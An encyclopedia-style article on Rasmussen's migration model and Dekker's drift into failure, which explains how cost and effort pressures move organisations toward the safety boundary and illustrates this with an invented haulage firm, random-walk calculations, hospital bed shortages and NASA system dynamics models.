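# Rasmussen's migration model and drift into failure

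## Where the idea of gradual movement toward accidents came from

Rasmussen's migration model and drift into failure are closely related explanations of major accidents in organisations that run dangerous processes, such as airlines, ferry companies and chemical plants. Both trace an accident to ordinary work months or years earlier, and both hold that it can happen without anyone having been reckless. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen argued that competition and the wish to save effort push everyday practice toward the limit of safe operation. He called this movement migration. Sidney Dekker took up the idea in *Why we need new accident models* (2004) under the name drift into failure, by which he meant slow, incremental movement toward an accident through decisions that seemed normal to the people who made them.

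Both men wrote about sociotechnical systems, meaning people, organisations, rules and equipment that carry out work together. A hospital ward is one, since its nurses, rota, prescribing rules and infusion pumps jointly determine whether a patient gets the right dose. Designers usually protect hazardous systems with defence in depth, which means providing several protective layers so that the failure of one alone does not cause an accident. Parents who keep matches on a high shelf and fit a smoke alarm are using two such layers. The safety boundary is the limit beyond which people can no longer do the work safely, and the safety margin is the distance between that limit and the way they currently work.

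A decision is locally rational if it made sense given what the person making it knew, wanted and could see at the time. For example, a driver who sets off on worn tyres because the forecast is dry and the garage is shut until Monday is being locally rational, even if it then rains. The term describes how the choice looked to the person making it, not whether it was a good one.

### Human error as an explanation

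Rasmussen argued against the way investigators and safety engineers usually explained accidents. Their standard method, task analysis, breaks work into tasks and tasks into acts, and treats the written instruction as the correct sequence of acts. Any departure from that sequence counts as an error. Investigators who reason this way tend to stop looking for causes when they reach a train driver, a pilot or a process operator. Rasmussen wrote that accident reviewers often name human error as a determining factor in 70 to 80 per cent of cases. He gave no citation for the figure, treating it as common knowledge in his field.

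Rasmussen's first objection was that people practically never follow instructions to the letter. The person who writes an instruction cannot foresee every local circumstance, and usually writes it for one task in isolation, while the worker is juggling several. Most jobs also leave workers to decide for themselves how and when to do some things. Rasmussen pointed to strikes in which civil servants "work to rule". If strict obedience slows an office to a crawl, its normal output must depend on people bending the rules. Even in nuclear plants, where operators have little freedom, the studies he cited, including a field study at the Pickering nuclear station, found that operators repeatedly modified their instructions. He judged these violations quite rational given the workload and the time available.

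The second objection follows from the first. If people depart from the rules on every shift, they also do so on the shift that ends in an accident, and an investigator who looks for a broken rule will find one. The person who broke it was probably following established practice and may well be punished for it. The finding is a weak explanation because the same departure came before many uneventful days. Rasmussen also argued that if an extra safety measure had removed the particular trigger, another would very likely have set off the accident later. No single case can confirm this counterfactual, and it is plausible only where the system has already lost most of its protection.

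Dekker shares this criticism of procedures. In *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (2003), he described operators as caught in a double bind. They can fail to adapt a procedure when the situation demands it, or adapt it and have the adaptation fail, and a critic can fault them for either after an accident.

Rasmussen offered an explanation other than human error for four well-known disasters: the chemical accidents at Flixborough and Bhopal, the Chernobyl reactor explosion, and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. He argued that the court reports showed organisations whose behaviour had moved systematically toward an accident under pressure to be cost-effective, rather than independent failures that happened to coincide.

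### Rasmussen's path at Risø

Rasmussen came to this view slowly, from a background in engineering. Rouse, Sheridan and Pejtersen write in a memorial tribute for the US National Academy of Engineering that he joined Risø, the research establishment of Denmark's Atomic Energy Commission, in 1956. From 1962 to 1987 he headed its Electronics Department, which supplied control equipment for other departments' experiments.

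Kant (2016) explains in *The Human as a System Component in Nuclear Installations* that engineers in the 1960s treated nuclear plant reliability as a strictly technical matter, and that one of Rasmussen's first reports dealt with reactor instrumentation with redundant channels. But designers cannot anticipate every combination of rare faults, and extra equipment for very rare ones may cost too much. A human operator can improvise but can also err, and a 1976 report by Rasmussen and J. R. Taylor called the human element "the imp of the system".

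Rasmussen's group therefore went into control rooms and had operators think aloud as they made decisions. He found that operators get used to a task, adapt to it and start to miss steps without noticing. Kant traces part of Rasmussen's thinking on this to the writer Xavier de Maistre, who burned his hand on hot fire tongs while making toast. De Maistre explained that his soul had wandered off and left the "beast" of habit in charge. Rasmussen's model of the operator similarly has a fast subconscious part for routine control and a slower conscious part for unfamiliar situations. He later described whole companies adapting in the same way as individual operators.

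Rasmussen wrote in 1997 that comparing his group's designs with accident records had led them to study the interface between people and machines, and so to psychology. From the operators they moved to the people who prepared the operators' working conditions, then to errors in management decisions. Management's commitment to safety looked like a major problem, and society tries to secure that commitment through regulation, so they finally brought in experts on law. Rasmussen then returned to control engineering, this time to analyse the whole society, because the group had often seen attempts to make one part of a system safer fail when people adapted to the change in ways nobody had predicted. Le Coze, in *Reflecting on Jens Rasmussen's legacy*, traces much of this programme to cybernetics, the study of control and feedback.

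### The levels of control

Rasmussen drew the people who control a hazard as a stack of levels, with government at the top and the hazardous process at the bottom. Instructions become more detailed as they pass down the stack, and information about what is happening passes up.

| Level | What it passes down | What comes back from below |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Laws | Safety reviews and accident analyses |
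| Regulators and industry associations | Regulations | Incident reports |
| Company | Company policy | Reviews of operations |
| Management | Plans | Logs and work reports |
| Staff | Actions on the process | Observations and data |

People at each level must interpret what reaches them and add local detail before acting on it. A legislator sets priorities among safety, employment and trade, a regulator turns those priorities into rules for a kind of workplace, and a company fits the rules to its own equipment.

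This arrangement works well enough in a stable industry, but Rasmussen worried that outside pressures now changed the levels at different speeds. Technology changed fastest, management structures more slowly, and legislation slowest. He noted that regulators in the United States typically needed six to ten years to develop adequate detailed rules. Meanwhile, markets pushed companies toward short-term financial survival. He recalled that after a Scandinavian ferry accident, a marine safety official said on television that safety at sea might decline because banks and investors were increasingly operating the ships.

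Research had the same gaps. Political scientists and lawyers studied the top of the hierarchy, organisational sociologists and management scholars the middle, and psychologists and engineers the bottom. Management researchers compared managers across industries but paid little attention to what the industries made or how it could kill people. Rasmussen wanted studies that took one hazard and examined everyone whose decisions affected it, at every level. In *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, Rasmussen and Svedung (2000) developed this into a programme for companies and rescue services. They stressed that people are a safety resource as well as a source of error, because they can adapt when conditions change.

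### From Turner to Dekker

The idea that disasters build up over time is older than Rasmussen's paper. The British sociologist Barry Turner set it out in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), which drew on official inquiries. According to the 2023 retrospective *Barry Turner*, his sequence begins when everyone's beliefs about the hazards, and the precautions based on them, seem adequate. The next stage is an incubation period, in which events that contradict those beliefs accumulate and nobody notices them or grasps what they mean. A precipitating event then exposes the accumulated problems, and the disaster, the rescue and a revision of beliefs follow.

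Turner gave several reasons why the warnings go unheeded. Beliefs are rigid, a "decoy" problem draws attention away from a larger one, and insiders dismiss complaints from outsiders. Information gets lost in complex situations. Precautions fall out of date, so breaches go unnoticed, and people are reluctant to fear the worst. By the time disaster strikes, so many problems have accumulated that, in Turner's words, "the nature of the last error is relatively unimportant". Rasmussen later wrote something similar about triggers. Turner mainly explained why people miss the signs. Rasmussen added that steady pressure to reduce cost and effort keeps practice moving in one direction.

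Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examined how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger on its fatal 1986 flight. She described a normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept as normal what it once treated as a warning. She also reported that the case supported Turner's findings about information, and argued that competition, NASA's structure and the way it was regulated determined who knew what at the agency.

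Rasmussen's paper followed in 1997. Three years later, in *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook analysed the accidental shooting down of American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. In *Disaster Incubation*, Ansell summarises Snook's idea of practical drift, in which separate groups settle into routines that work well locally but conflict with wider standards.

Dekker's 2004 paper applied the idea to the crash of Alaska Airlines flight 261, in which a worn part in the tail failed after the airline had lengthened its maintenance intervals step by step. Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) extended the argument from aviation to cases such as the collapse of sub-prime lending and the oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. In *Drifting into failure*, Pruchnicki and Dekker (2013) connected drift back to Turner by treating it as a theory of what drives the incubation period.

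The agreement among these authors is weaker evidence than it may appear. They did not all reach it independently. Vaughan knew Turner's work, and Dekker quoted a sentence from Rasmussen and Svedung to describe the accidents at the end of drift. These authors also argued largely from accidents that had happened. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in a passage that *Barry Turner* reproduces, objected that accident investigations examine only the systems that failed and leave out systems with the same characteristics that did not fail.

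### Control or complexity

Rasmussen and Dekker largely agree on why accidents happen. Both see accidents as a by-product of normal work under scarcity and competition, in which people in separate departments make sensible decisions but cannot see their combined effect. They disagree about what kind of theory is needed to explain this.

Rasmussen treated safety as a control problem, in the engineer's sense of keeping a process within limits by measuring its state and correcting it. The analyst takes a particular hazard, identifies everyone whose decisions affect it, and asks what each person is trying to achieve, what they can do, and what they learn about the actual state of the process. "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel", he wrote. For example, if the manager who sets a ferry's timetable never hears how the crew manage to keep to it, the analyst has found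 a specific defect that the company can repair.

Dekker distrusts the search for specific defects. In 2004 he criticised models that treat an organisation as a machine with parts, especially those that depict an accident as a path through holes in successive layers of defence. The best known of these is the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model. Dekker granted that such models accurately list the deficiencies after an accident, and that the list gives an organisation something to fix. But they do not explain how the holes formed or why nobody inside the organisation saw them as holes at the time. In the Alaska case, the committees and approvals meant to protect the aircraft had helped to lengthen the intervals. By 2011 Dekker was drawing on complexity theory, which studies systems whose behaviour arises from interactions among many parts and cannot be predicted from any one of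 them. Ansell reports that from this position he criticised even Turner as too "Newtonian", meaning too mechanical and too interested in the component that broke.

Rasmussen and Dekker are closer than Dekker's vocabulary makes them seem. Rasmussen also rejected explanations built from separate acts and errors, and insisted that a system is more than the sum of its elements. In practice, they differ on how much anyone can know in advance. Rasmussen thought that analysts who studied one type of hazard closely could identify its safety boundary and make it visible to the people working near it. Dekker was more doubtful, at least about very safe industries such as commercial aviation. He argued that accidents there grow out of combinations of ordinary conditions, none of which seems worth an incident report at the time.

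## How cost and effort pressures push work toward the safety boundary

Rasmussen summed up migration in a diagram showing a space of possible ways of working, enclosed by three boundaries, with pressures acting on whatever lies inside. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005), a paper on hospitals, calls an organisation's current position in that space its operating point.

An imaginary haulage firm has 20 lorries that carry building materials. Its manager decides how long drivers work, how much each lorry carries and how thoroughly drivers check the vehicles before leaving. At the start, drivers work nine hours a day, each lorry makes one delivery of 18 tonnes, and the check takes 20 minutes.

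If the firm operates beyond the boundary of economic failure, it loses money and eventually closes. Each lorry costs £700 a day to run, whatever it carries, and customers pay £40 a tonne, so a lorry breaks even at 17.5 tonnes a day. The boundary can move even if the firm changes nothing. If customers cut the rate to £38, the break-even load rises to about 18.4 tonnes, and a firm still carrying 18 tonnes per lorry loses £16 per lorry a day.

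Beyond the boundary of unacceptable workload, staff cannot or will not do the work. If the manager keeps adding deliveries until drivers work 14 hours a day, some will go off sick and others will join a competitor.

The remaining boundary is the safety boundary, which Rasmussen called the "boundary of functionally acceptable performance". In the haulage firm, a driver crosses it when tiredness, load weight and brake wear together mean the driver can no longer reliably stop at the bottom of a long hill. A rested driver with new brakes can manage a load that would be dangerous for a tired driver with worn ones.

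### How the two pressures combine

A gradient is a steady pressure that makes some changes in working practice more attractive than others, and Rasmussen drew two. Management's push for efficiency moves practice away from economic failure, and workers' search for easier ways to do the job moves it away from overload.

These pressures partly conflict. Management alone would add deliveries until the drivers rebelled, and the drivers alone would shorten the day until the firm went bankrupt. Since each side resists changes that hurt it, the changes that last tend to save both money and effort. Similarly, when two people tow a barge from opposite banks of a canal, their sideways pulls cancel out and the barge moves forward.

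The haulage firm might consider these changes:

| Change | Firm's finances | Drivers' effort | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a delivery to each driver's day | Better | More | Smaller |
| Hire more drivers and shorten the day | Worse | Less | Larger |
| Carry the daily 360 tonnes in 18 loads instead of 20 | Better | Less | Smaller |
| Cut the vehicle check from 20 minutes to 5 | Better | Less | Smaller |
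| Find a shorter route that avoids the hill | Better | Less | Larger |

Drivers will resist the extra delivery and management will resist the hiring, but neither has an everyday reason to resist the heavier loads or the shorter check.

The argument has a gap, because some changes, like the shorter route, help everyone, and the firm will gladly make those too. The two pressures push work to the safety boundary only when such improvements are scarce and further savings have to come from the safety margin. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel made a related objection, quoted on the online course page *Rasmussen and practical drift*, that variation in how people work normally produces "a drift to success", as people learn to handle uncertainty. A firm might first spend years finding better routes and then, when customers cut the rate, have only the vehicle check left to shorten.

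Research on building sites describes similar pressures. *The Impact of Coworkers' Safety Violations on an Individual Worker* defines routine violations as those workers commit to finish a job on time or to save themselves time or effort. It separates these from situational violations, which result from obstacles such as a lack of safety equipment. Situational violations fit the diagram less well. For example, a driver who leaves without wheel chocks because the depot has run out is not saving effort, although an earlier cost cut may explain the shortage.

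### Experiment as part of the job

Workers find the changes that move work along these gradients by trying things out wherever their instructions leave them free to choose. The haulage firm's manual may require checks of the brakes, tyres and straps without specifying their order or whether drivers can start them while the loaders are still working, so each driver decides. Rasmussen listed workload, cost-effectiveness, the risk of failure and the "joy of exploration" among the criteria that guide this search. The workers he described care about safety, but they weigh it against other things.

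He compared the resulting variety to Brownian movement, the random motion of molecules in a gas. One driver hurries the tyre check because it is raining. Another leaves the straps to a loader he trusts, and a third takes the hill because the main road is shut. These variations are random, and some days' checks will be longer than usual, but work drifts toward less effort because people keep the changes that save them trouble. A driver who finds he can do the check in five minutes has little reason to go back to 20, and he will probably tell the others.

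Random variation can also cause an accident when the operating point is already close to the safety boundary. A driver who takes a bend slightly too fast may come to no harm with an 18-tonne load but overturn the lorry with a 23-tonne one.

A stricter manual would not stop the experiments, because an organisation has to meet contradictory demands. *Scaling the social dynamics of useful rule breaking* explains "functional illegality", the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's term for behaviour that violates an organisation's formal expectations but is useful to it. If the haulage firm promises delivery by four o'clock and forbids drivers to leave before a full check, someone has to break one of these commitments when a lorry is loaded late.

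### Ordinary motives

None of this requires negligence or bad intent. When the rate falls, the manager may suggest fuller loads to avoid redundancies, and the dispatcher may give the heaviest load to whichever lorry gets back first. Both decisions are locally rational. Rasmussen found in field studies that people doing familiar work rarely analyse a situation from scratch. They use only the information they need to choose among options they already know. The dispatcher therefore uses the time each lorry returned, but probably not the state of its brakes.

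People may also break rules for someone else's benefit. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review of earlier research, found studies that described workarounds as necessary to deliver care or in the patient's best interest. Fewer than a third of the studies explicitly examined how nurses thought about workarounds, and some nurses considered them unsafe in particular contexts. The review therefore shows that nurses can depart from procedure with good intentions, but not how often this happens. It also suggests that Rasmussen's two gradients do not fully explain these departures, since a nurse who bends a rule to help a patient may create more work for herself.

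*Rasmussen and practical drift* distinguishes migration from a deliberate plan in which someone chooses the end state in advance and introduces it in small steps so that opponents will not notice. An owner who always wanted 24-tonne loads and raised the weight by a tonne a month to avoid a dispute would be following such a plan. Individuals can still be at fault under the migration model. A driver who signs for a check he never did may well be negligent, but the firm could end up just as close to the safety boundary with honest drivers.

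Rasmussen also mapped the causes of a real accident in which a lorry went into a roadside ditch, its tank ruptured, and oil spilled into a drinking-water supply. The map includes immediate circumstances, such as snow, a narrow road and another lorry blocking the way, along with transport schedules, competition, tank design and road maintenance. It is good evidence that decisions in several organisations can combine to cause an accident, but weaker evidence for migration, because it does not show whether practice had been safer before.

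### The perceived boundary

Workers usually cannot see the safety boundary, so they rely on the perceived boundary, which is where they believe the limit lies. Rasmussen drew this as a separate line on the safe side of the real one and labelled the gap between them the "error margin". This differs from the safety margin, which runs from the operating point to the real boundary.

Suppose a rested driver can safely take up to 24 tonnes down the hill, the drivers believe the limit is 22, and the firm loads 18. The error margin is two tonnes and the safety margin is six. Then the brakes wear, and the real limit falls to 21. The safety margin has halved, although the firm still loads 18 tonnes. The perceived boundary is now a tonne above the real one, so a driver who takes 22 tonnes, thinking he is just within the limit, is over it.

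Cook and Rasmussen argue that only accidents give unambiguous information about where the real boundary is. That is plausible for a hospital, where many people and departments affect one another. It is less true of a single lorry, because the haulage firm could learn a lot by testing the lorry's brakes on an empty track.

Cook and Rasmussen also added a line to the 1997 diagram, the marginal boundary, which is the limit an organisation treats as acceptable. For example, the haulage firm might have a house rule of 20 tonnes even though its drivers think 22 is safe. If a lorry accidentally leaves with 21 tonnes while its brakes are still good, it breaks the house rule without crossing the safety boundary. People often call such episodes near misses.

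The last element of the diagram is the counter-gradient, a steady pressure away from the safety boundary. Rasmussen's example is a safety campaign. If the manager asks about brake checks every morning, drivers have a reason to spend 20 minutes on them, but they will be tempted to do the shorter check again when he stops asking.

### A model of forces, without units

Rasmussen took the form of the model from thermodynamics, which can describe a gas by its boundaries and gradients without following each particle and collision. He wanted a similar description of work that didn't depend on tracking every act and error.

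Unlike a physicist's model, the diagram has no units on its axes. It shows which way the pressures act, but a manager cannot calculate from it how far the firm is from an accident. The haulage firm's safety margin could be measured in tonnes only because the driver's tiredness and the weather stayed fixed. In practice, nobody knows how many extra tonnes of bricks would add the same risk as an hour of lost sleep.

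Researchers who apply the model therefore have to decide what to measure. *Visualizing healthcare system variability and resilience* built on the model to study how patients moved through the health system after discharge from a Swedish psychiatric clinic. Patient movements can be counted, but another team could reasonably have measured something else and got a different result.

Cook and Rasmussen describe the model as "descriptive rather than normative", meaning it does not prescribe where an organisation ought to operate. Rasmussen originally claimed only that behaviour will "very likely" migrate under strong gradients. This caution makes the model hard to refute with a single case. If the haulage firm's loads stay the same for ten years, a defender can always answer that the gradients must have been weak or the counter-gradient strong. A fair test would have to measure those pressures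 separately from the movement they are meant to explain.

Crossing the safety boundary does not always cause an accident either. Rasmussen wrote that an error or accident may occur if the crossing is irreversible. If a lorry's brakes fade on the hill, the driver can steer into a gravel escape lane and stop, but if the road has no such lane, he may hit the traffic at the bottom. Cook and Rasmussen's later version blurs this distinction by also calling the line the accident boundary. The distinction matters because a firm may cross the safety boundary repeatedly without having an accident.

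The blog post *Transgressing the boundaries* compares Rasmussen's model with one by the safety researcher David Woods, in which an organisation works inside an envelope with several boundaries and crossing any of them can lead to an accident. The post describes Rasmussen's economic and workload boundaries as generally unreachable, because the pressures push work away from them. That seems too strong, since haulage firms go bankrupt and drivers work to exhaustion. An overworked driver is also more likely to crash, so the workload and safety boundaries can overlap, although Rasmussen's diagram separates them.

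### When the pressures are more evenly balanced

Migration depends on people feeling the pressures of cost and effort far more often than they see accidents. The haulage firm sees its bank balance every week and its drivers feel tired every evening, while a brake failure may come once in ten years. Cutting the check to five minutes saves the 20 drivers a combined five hours a day. Cook and Rasmussen argue that organisations far from the safety boundary tend to move closer because, in the absence of accidents, staying so far away takes too much money or effort. This imbalance is larger in some places than in others.

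Rasmussen noted that where small accidents are common, companies can measure safety directly by counting injuries. If one loader a month crushes a finger at the depot, the manager can see whether new equipment helps. Brake failures are too rare to track this way, so the firm could become safer for its loaders while moving toward a serious crash.

In other kinds of work, people can feel the limit as they approach it. A driver on an icy bend feels the tyres begin to slide and slows down. Rasmussen thought this feedback tends to keep performance close to the point of losing control rather than let it move steadily past. He also cited traffic research by Taylor, who observed that drivers keep their arousal constant by speeding up when conditions become too undemanding. The gradient toward least effort does not explain that behaviour.

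Cost pressure can also encourage care. Rasmussen pointed out that shutting down a process plant is expensive, so companies work hard to avoid the operator errors and minor faults that trigger a shutdown. But the same expense gives staff a reason to hesitate before stopping a plant that may be in trouble.

Customers could have a similar effect if they penalise hazards they can see. If a builders' merchant inspects every lorry at the gate and turns away any with bald tyres, good tyres earn the haulage firm money every day, so cost pressure pushes tyre maintenance away from the safety boundary. But the merchant cannot see how long the driver slept, and the firm might pay for the tyres by lengthening his hours. Customer pressure works only on hazards that customers can recognise and care about, and only if they can take their business elsewhere.

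Sometimes customers like the risk. The cruise ship Costa Concordia crashed near the Italian island of Giglio in 2012, killing 32 people, after its captain took it close to shore in a "ship's salute". The company's directors had promoted such salutes as a marketing tool, according to a criminal suit quoted in *Rasmussen and practical drift*.

Regulation can make safety pressure steadier too. Cook and Rasmussen say that organisations in American commercial aviation and nuclear power, which regulators watch closely, keep to relatively fixed limits. Even so, Dekker's main example of drift, Alaska Airlines, comes from commercial aviation.

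Cost pressure also varies over time. Rasmussen and Svedung wrote that competition makes decision-makers focus on short-term financial criteria "during economic crisis", a qualification missing from the equivalent sentence in the 1997 paper. A haulage firm with plenty of orders and few competitors might leave its 20-minute check alone for years. *Is it safe to conduct interventional research?* argues that health workers may rely less on workarounds and return to good practice when pressure on them eases, although workarounds can become entrenched if the pressure lasts. If that is right, staff have their own reasons to move back toward safety. In Rasmussen's diagram, only campaigns push work back toward safety, so without a campaign, weaker gradients would slow the movement toward the boundary but not reverse it.

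## How fast the margin is used up, and when movement is unstable

The migration diagram shows which way work tends to move, but not how fast. A simple calculation can illustrate how the time to reach the safety boundary depends on the width of the margin, the strength of the pressure and the amount of random variation. The calculation is not Rasmussen's own, but it takes literally his comparison of everyday variation to Brownian movement.

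Suppose the haulage firm could combine load, brake wear and driver tiredness into a single score, and that its safety margin, d, is 100 points on this scale. Pressures to cut cost and effort use up an average of m = 1 point a month. The monthly change has a standard deviation, s, of five points, so the firm might lose six points in a busy month and gain four in a quiet one.

### Arrival times

The mean time to reach the boundary is d/m, or 100 months, a little over eight years. But two firms with the same margin and the same pressures can reach the boundary years apart. Good and bad months partly cancel out, but after 100 months a firm is typically about 50 points ahead of or behind the average (5 × √100). At one point a month, 50 points takes 50 months to cover, so the standard deviation of the arrival time is 50 months. In general, the variance is d × s²/m³. About one firm in nine would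 use up its whole margin within 50 months, half the average time.

If the manager halves the net pressure, so that m is 0.5, the mean time doubles to 200 months. The standard deviation nearly triples, to about 141 months, because random changes have longer to build up and the firm takes two months to cover each point.

Suppose the manager asks about brake checks every morning, and this counter-gradient moves the firm half a point a month away from the boundary. A run of bad months could still use up the margin, but the chance of this ever happening is exp(−2 × 0.5 × 100/25), or about 1.8%. The chance of ever losing 25 points is about 37%. To lose 100 points, the firm has to lose 25 four times over, which has a probability of 0.37⁴, or roughly 1.8%.

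| Starting margin | Average monthly movement | Mean time to boundary | Standard deviation | Chance of ever reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 toward | 100 months | 50 months | Certain |
| 200 | 1 toward | 200 months | 71 months | Certain |
| 100 | 0.5 toward | 200 months | 141 months | Certain |
| 100 | 0.5 away | Usually never arrives | – | 1.8% |

A wider margin therefore delays the firm's arrival at the boundary, while reversing the net pressure makes it unlikely to arrive at all. If the firm doubles its margin by fitting better brakes to every lorry, it gains another 100 months on average but still reaches the boundary. If the pressures balanced exactly, random variation would still eventually carry every firm to the boundary, although half of them would take more than 73 years.

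### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes constant pressure. If the firm loses one point in the first month and the monthly loss then grows by 0.02 points each month, the average movement uses up the margin in about 62 months instead of 100. The loss could instead slow down if people become more careful as they get closer to the limit, as a driver does when the tyres slide on an icy bend. If the firm loses 1% of the remaining margin each month, the margin halves about every 69 months and the average movement alone never uses it up. During the first year, the two firms' margins would look almost identical.

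The calculation also assumes a fixed boundary. If worn brakes bring the boundary half a point closer each month while the firm moves one point toward it, the gap closes at 1.5 points a month and lasts about 67 months. If the firm is instead moving half a point a month away from the boundary, the same wear cancels out the benefit of the counter-gradient.

The 1.8% figure also depends on the margin being able to grow forever. Safety costs money, so a firm that kept adding to its margin would eventually go bankrupt. If the haulage firm cannot afford a margin of more than 100 points, it will eventually reach the safety boundary even with the net pressure reversed. This would take about 2,480 months on average, or just over 200 years, so the counter-gradient is still very effective as long as someone maintains it.

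All these numbers are invented, since Rasmussen's diagram has no units. *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* (Krasnovsky, 2026) describes how hard it is to make the model measurable even for software, where the components of signals such as effort and remaining margin change over time. The calculation is therefore useful only for comparing the effects of different changes.

### Stable and unstable operating points

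Every example so far has kept the standard deviation s at five points, but Cook and Rasmussen argue that the size of an organisation's movements matters as much as its distance from the boundary. They call an operating point stable when its movements are small and, over time, random. A stable organisation can work close to the boundary for long periods because it rarely moves far. An unstable one makes sudden large movements, which can take it from low risk to high risk before anyone has time to react.

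Suppose a firm has a margin of 20 points and its monthly changes have a standard deviation of two, while its competitor has a margin of 100 points and a standard deviation of 20. If neither is under net pressure, the random-walk calculation gives a chance of reaching the boundary within a year of about 0.4% for the firm with the narrower margin and 15% for its competitor.

Large movements also make a counter-gradient less effective. If the haulage firm moves an average of half a point a month away from the boundary, raising s from five to 20 increases its chance of ever reaching the boundary from 1.8% to about 78%. Yet Cook and Rasmussen found that safety work in 2005 concentrated on weakening the gradients or shifting the boundaries, with little or no work on making the movements smaller.

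### Hospitals that "go solid"

Cook and Rasmussen's main example of small movements suddenly becoming large is a hospital that runs out of beds. They call this "going solid", a slang term from nuclear power. Operators can manage a steam boiler while it contains both steam and water, but when water fills it, its behaviour changes abruptly and it becomes hard to control.

Spare beds act as a buffer for a hospital, roughly as steam does for the boiler. If intensive care is full but the recovery room has space, a new patient can wait there and the surgeons can keep operating. Engineers call such a system loosely coupled, meaning that trouble in one part has little effect on the others. When every unit is full, the hospital becomes tightly coupled, and a problem in one unit affects all the others.

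Cook and Rasmussen describe how this happened at a large American hospital. Near the end of a routine operation, a nurse told the recovery room that a patient was coming, and the staff there put the transfer on hold because they had no space. One of their patients should have gone straight to intensive care, but someone well enough for an ordinary ward was in the bed there. A man who was ready to go home was still in the ward bed, waiting for a relative to collect him, so the transfer from surgery depended on when the relative arrived.

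The hospital stayed in this condition for about five weeks. Nurses and administrators matched each operation's expected finish with another patient's expected discharge, and senior managers became involved in decisions about individual beds. This kept patients moving, but it left the hospital dependent on dozens of small predictions. It had become routine to start operations before a bed was available. In another case, staff had to halt an operation after the patient was under anaesthetic. They had expected an intensive care bed to become free, but the patient in it deteriorated and could not leave.

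That routine looks like an example of migration, since it saved time on most days and left less room for error on the others. Other adaptations made the shortage worse. Staff could delay an admission by claiming that a bed was still being cleaned, or keep a recovered patient in intensive care to save the bed for their next surgical case. Each choice makes sense for a unit that may not get the bed back, but together they keep the hospital full. Managers also have a financial reason to tolerate this, because a full hospital spreads its fixed costs over more patients.

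The cases are good evidence that a shortage can make distant parts of a hospital depend on each other, but much weaker evidence about accidents. Cook and Rasmussen describe no injury in either case and report no accident rates from before, during or after such a shortage. They claim only that going solid makes accidents more likely, harder to foresee and harder to recover from, which is plausible but still a prediction.

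### When the accepted limit moves

The marginal boundary, such as the haulage firm's house rule of 20 tonnes, can also move. Suppose the dispatcher sends out a few lorries with 21 tonnes on busy days and nothing goes wrong. After a year, 21 tonnes seems normal, the manager changes the rule, and on the next busy day the dispatcher loads 22. Cook and Rasmussen call such excursions "flirting with the margin" and the resulting change marginal creep. They expect the accepted limit to move outward gradually during long periods without an accident, and back inward all at once after a painful and well-publicised one.

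Creep can cancel out a safety improvement. If new brakes raise the safe load from 24 tonnes to 27 and the firm then raises its house rule from 20 to 23, the gap between the rule and the real limit is still four tonnes. The firm makes larger deliveries but has no more margin than before. Cook and Rasmussen warned that hospitals could use up the safety gains from information technology in the same way. They added that shared computer systems tie units more closely together, so the technology might also make the hospital's movements larger.

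Organisations can lower their safety targets in much the same way. Marais and Leveson's *Archetypes for Organisational Safety* points out that safety programmes cost money immediately but often take a long time to show results. A manager under pressure may therefore decide that the programme is failing and lower the target, or keep the target and postpone the deadline, which is less noticeable. Each concession makes the next one easier, so the paper recommends tying targets to an external standard, which makes any change more visible.

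### Simulating the feedback

In these examples, the results of past decisions change the pressures on later ones. A random walk with fixed numbers cannot represent that, so some researchers use system dynamics, which describes an organisation as quantities connected by feedback loops and calculates how they change over time. A reinforcing loop turns a change into further change in the same direction, while a balancing loop counteracts it, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room. Delays matter because people may act again before they see the effect of their earlier actions.

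*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* applies the method to the migration model. It simulates an organisation under pressure to improve performance, where the boundary of acceptable performance shifts and the organisation can end up operating close to the margin. The simulations reproduced the behaviour that Rasmussen and others had described in a variety of scenarios. This is a useful check that the verbal account is coherent, since forces that sound convincing in words may not produce the expected result when calculated. But it is not an independent test of migration, because the simulation started from Rasmussen's description.

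Marais and Leveson describe another loop that helps explain why pressure might grow over time. An organisation with many accidents introduces close oversight, and the accident rate falls. After some years, the oversight begins to look expensive and unnecessary, so managers reduce training and inspections. Accidents do not increase immediately, because the equipment is still in good condition and the staff still remember their training. The cut appears harmless, so managers who need to save money have little reason not to make another. In the random-walk calculation, m would then rise each year.

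*Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) used this loop in a model of NASA and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The model also included a loop called "pushing the limit", in which successful launches raise expectations and lead to pressure for more launches. In a simple version of the model, risk rose and fell in cycles, building up unnoticed while the programme seemed most successful.

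A larger version of the model suggested that risk can rise suddenly. When Dulac and colleagues increased the share of work that NASA gave to contractors, risk barely changed until NASA could no longer integrate the contractors' work and oversee its safety, and then risk rose steeply. A manager who looked only at the early increases would have concluded that contracting had no effect on risk.

How much to trust such results depends on where the equations come from. For the shuttle model, Dulac and colleagues drew on Leveson's long association with NASA, interviews, books and accident reports, including the report on Columbia. *A Hybrid Approach to the Creation of Dynamic Risk Management Models* describes a later model of NASA's exploration programme, for which Dulac, Owens and colleagues interviewed 44 people and ran extra tests where the experts disagreed. These methods are sensible, but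 many of the links in the models still rest on judgement. Because the shuttle team built their model to explain the Columbia accident, its agreement with that accident is weak evidence that it is right.

A simulation can show that the stated forces are able to produce the pattern, but not that they did so in any particular accident, because different forces might produce the same curve. For Columbia, an investigator would need records from before the accident showing that safety work shrank after successful launches, and because of them.

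Simulation may be more useful for finding how a proposed safeguard could fail. NASA had created an Independent Technical Authority, a group of senior engineers with power over safety decisions and protection from project budgets and schedules. Dulac and colleagues ran their model 200 times, randomly varying the assumptions about the authority by up to 30% in either direction. In more than 75% of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time, although complacency slowly eroded the quality of its safety analyses. In the other runs, its credibility rose briefly and then collapsed, and serious accidents became frequent. The accidents brought in more money for safety analysis, but by then the authority had too little credibility to use it, and its overloaded staff issued waivers to keep the shuttle flying. The 75% depends on the range of assumptions the modellers chose to test, so it is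 not an estimate of NASA's real chance of success.

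## Why the people involved cannot see the margin shrinking

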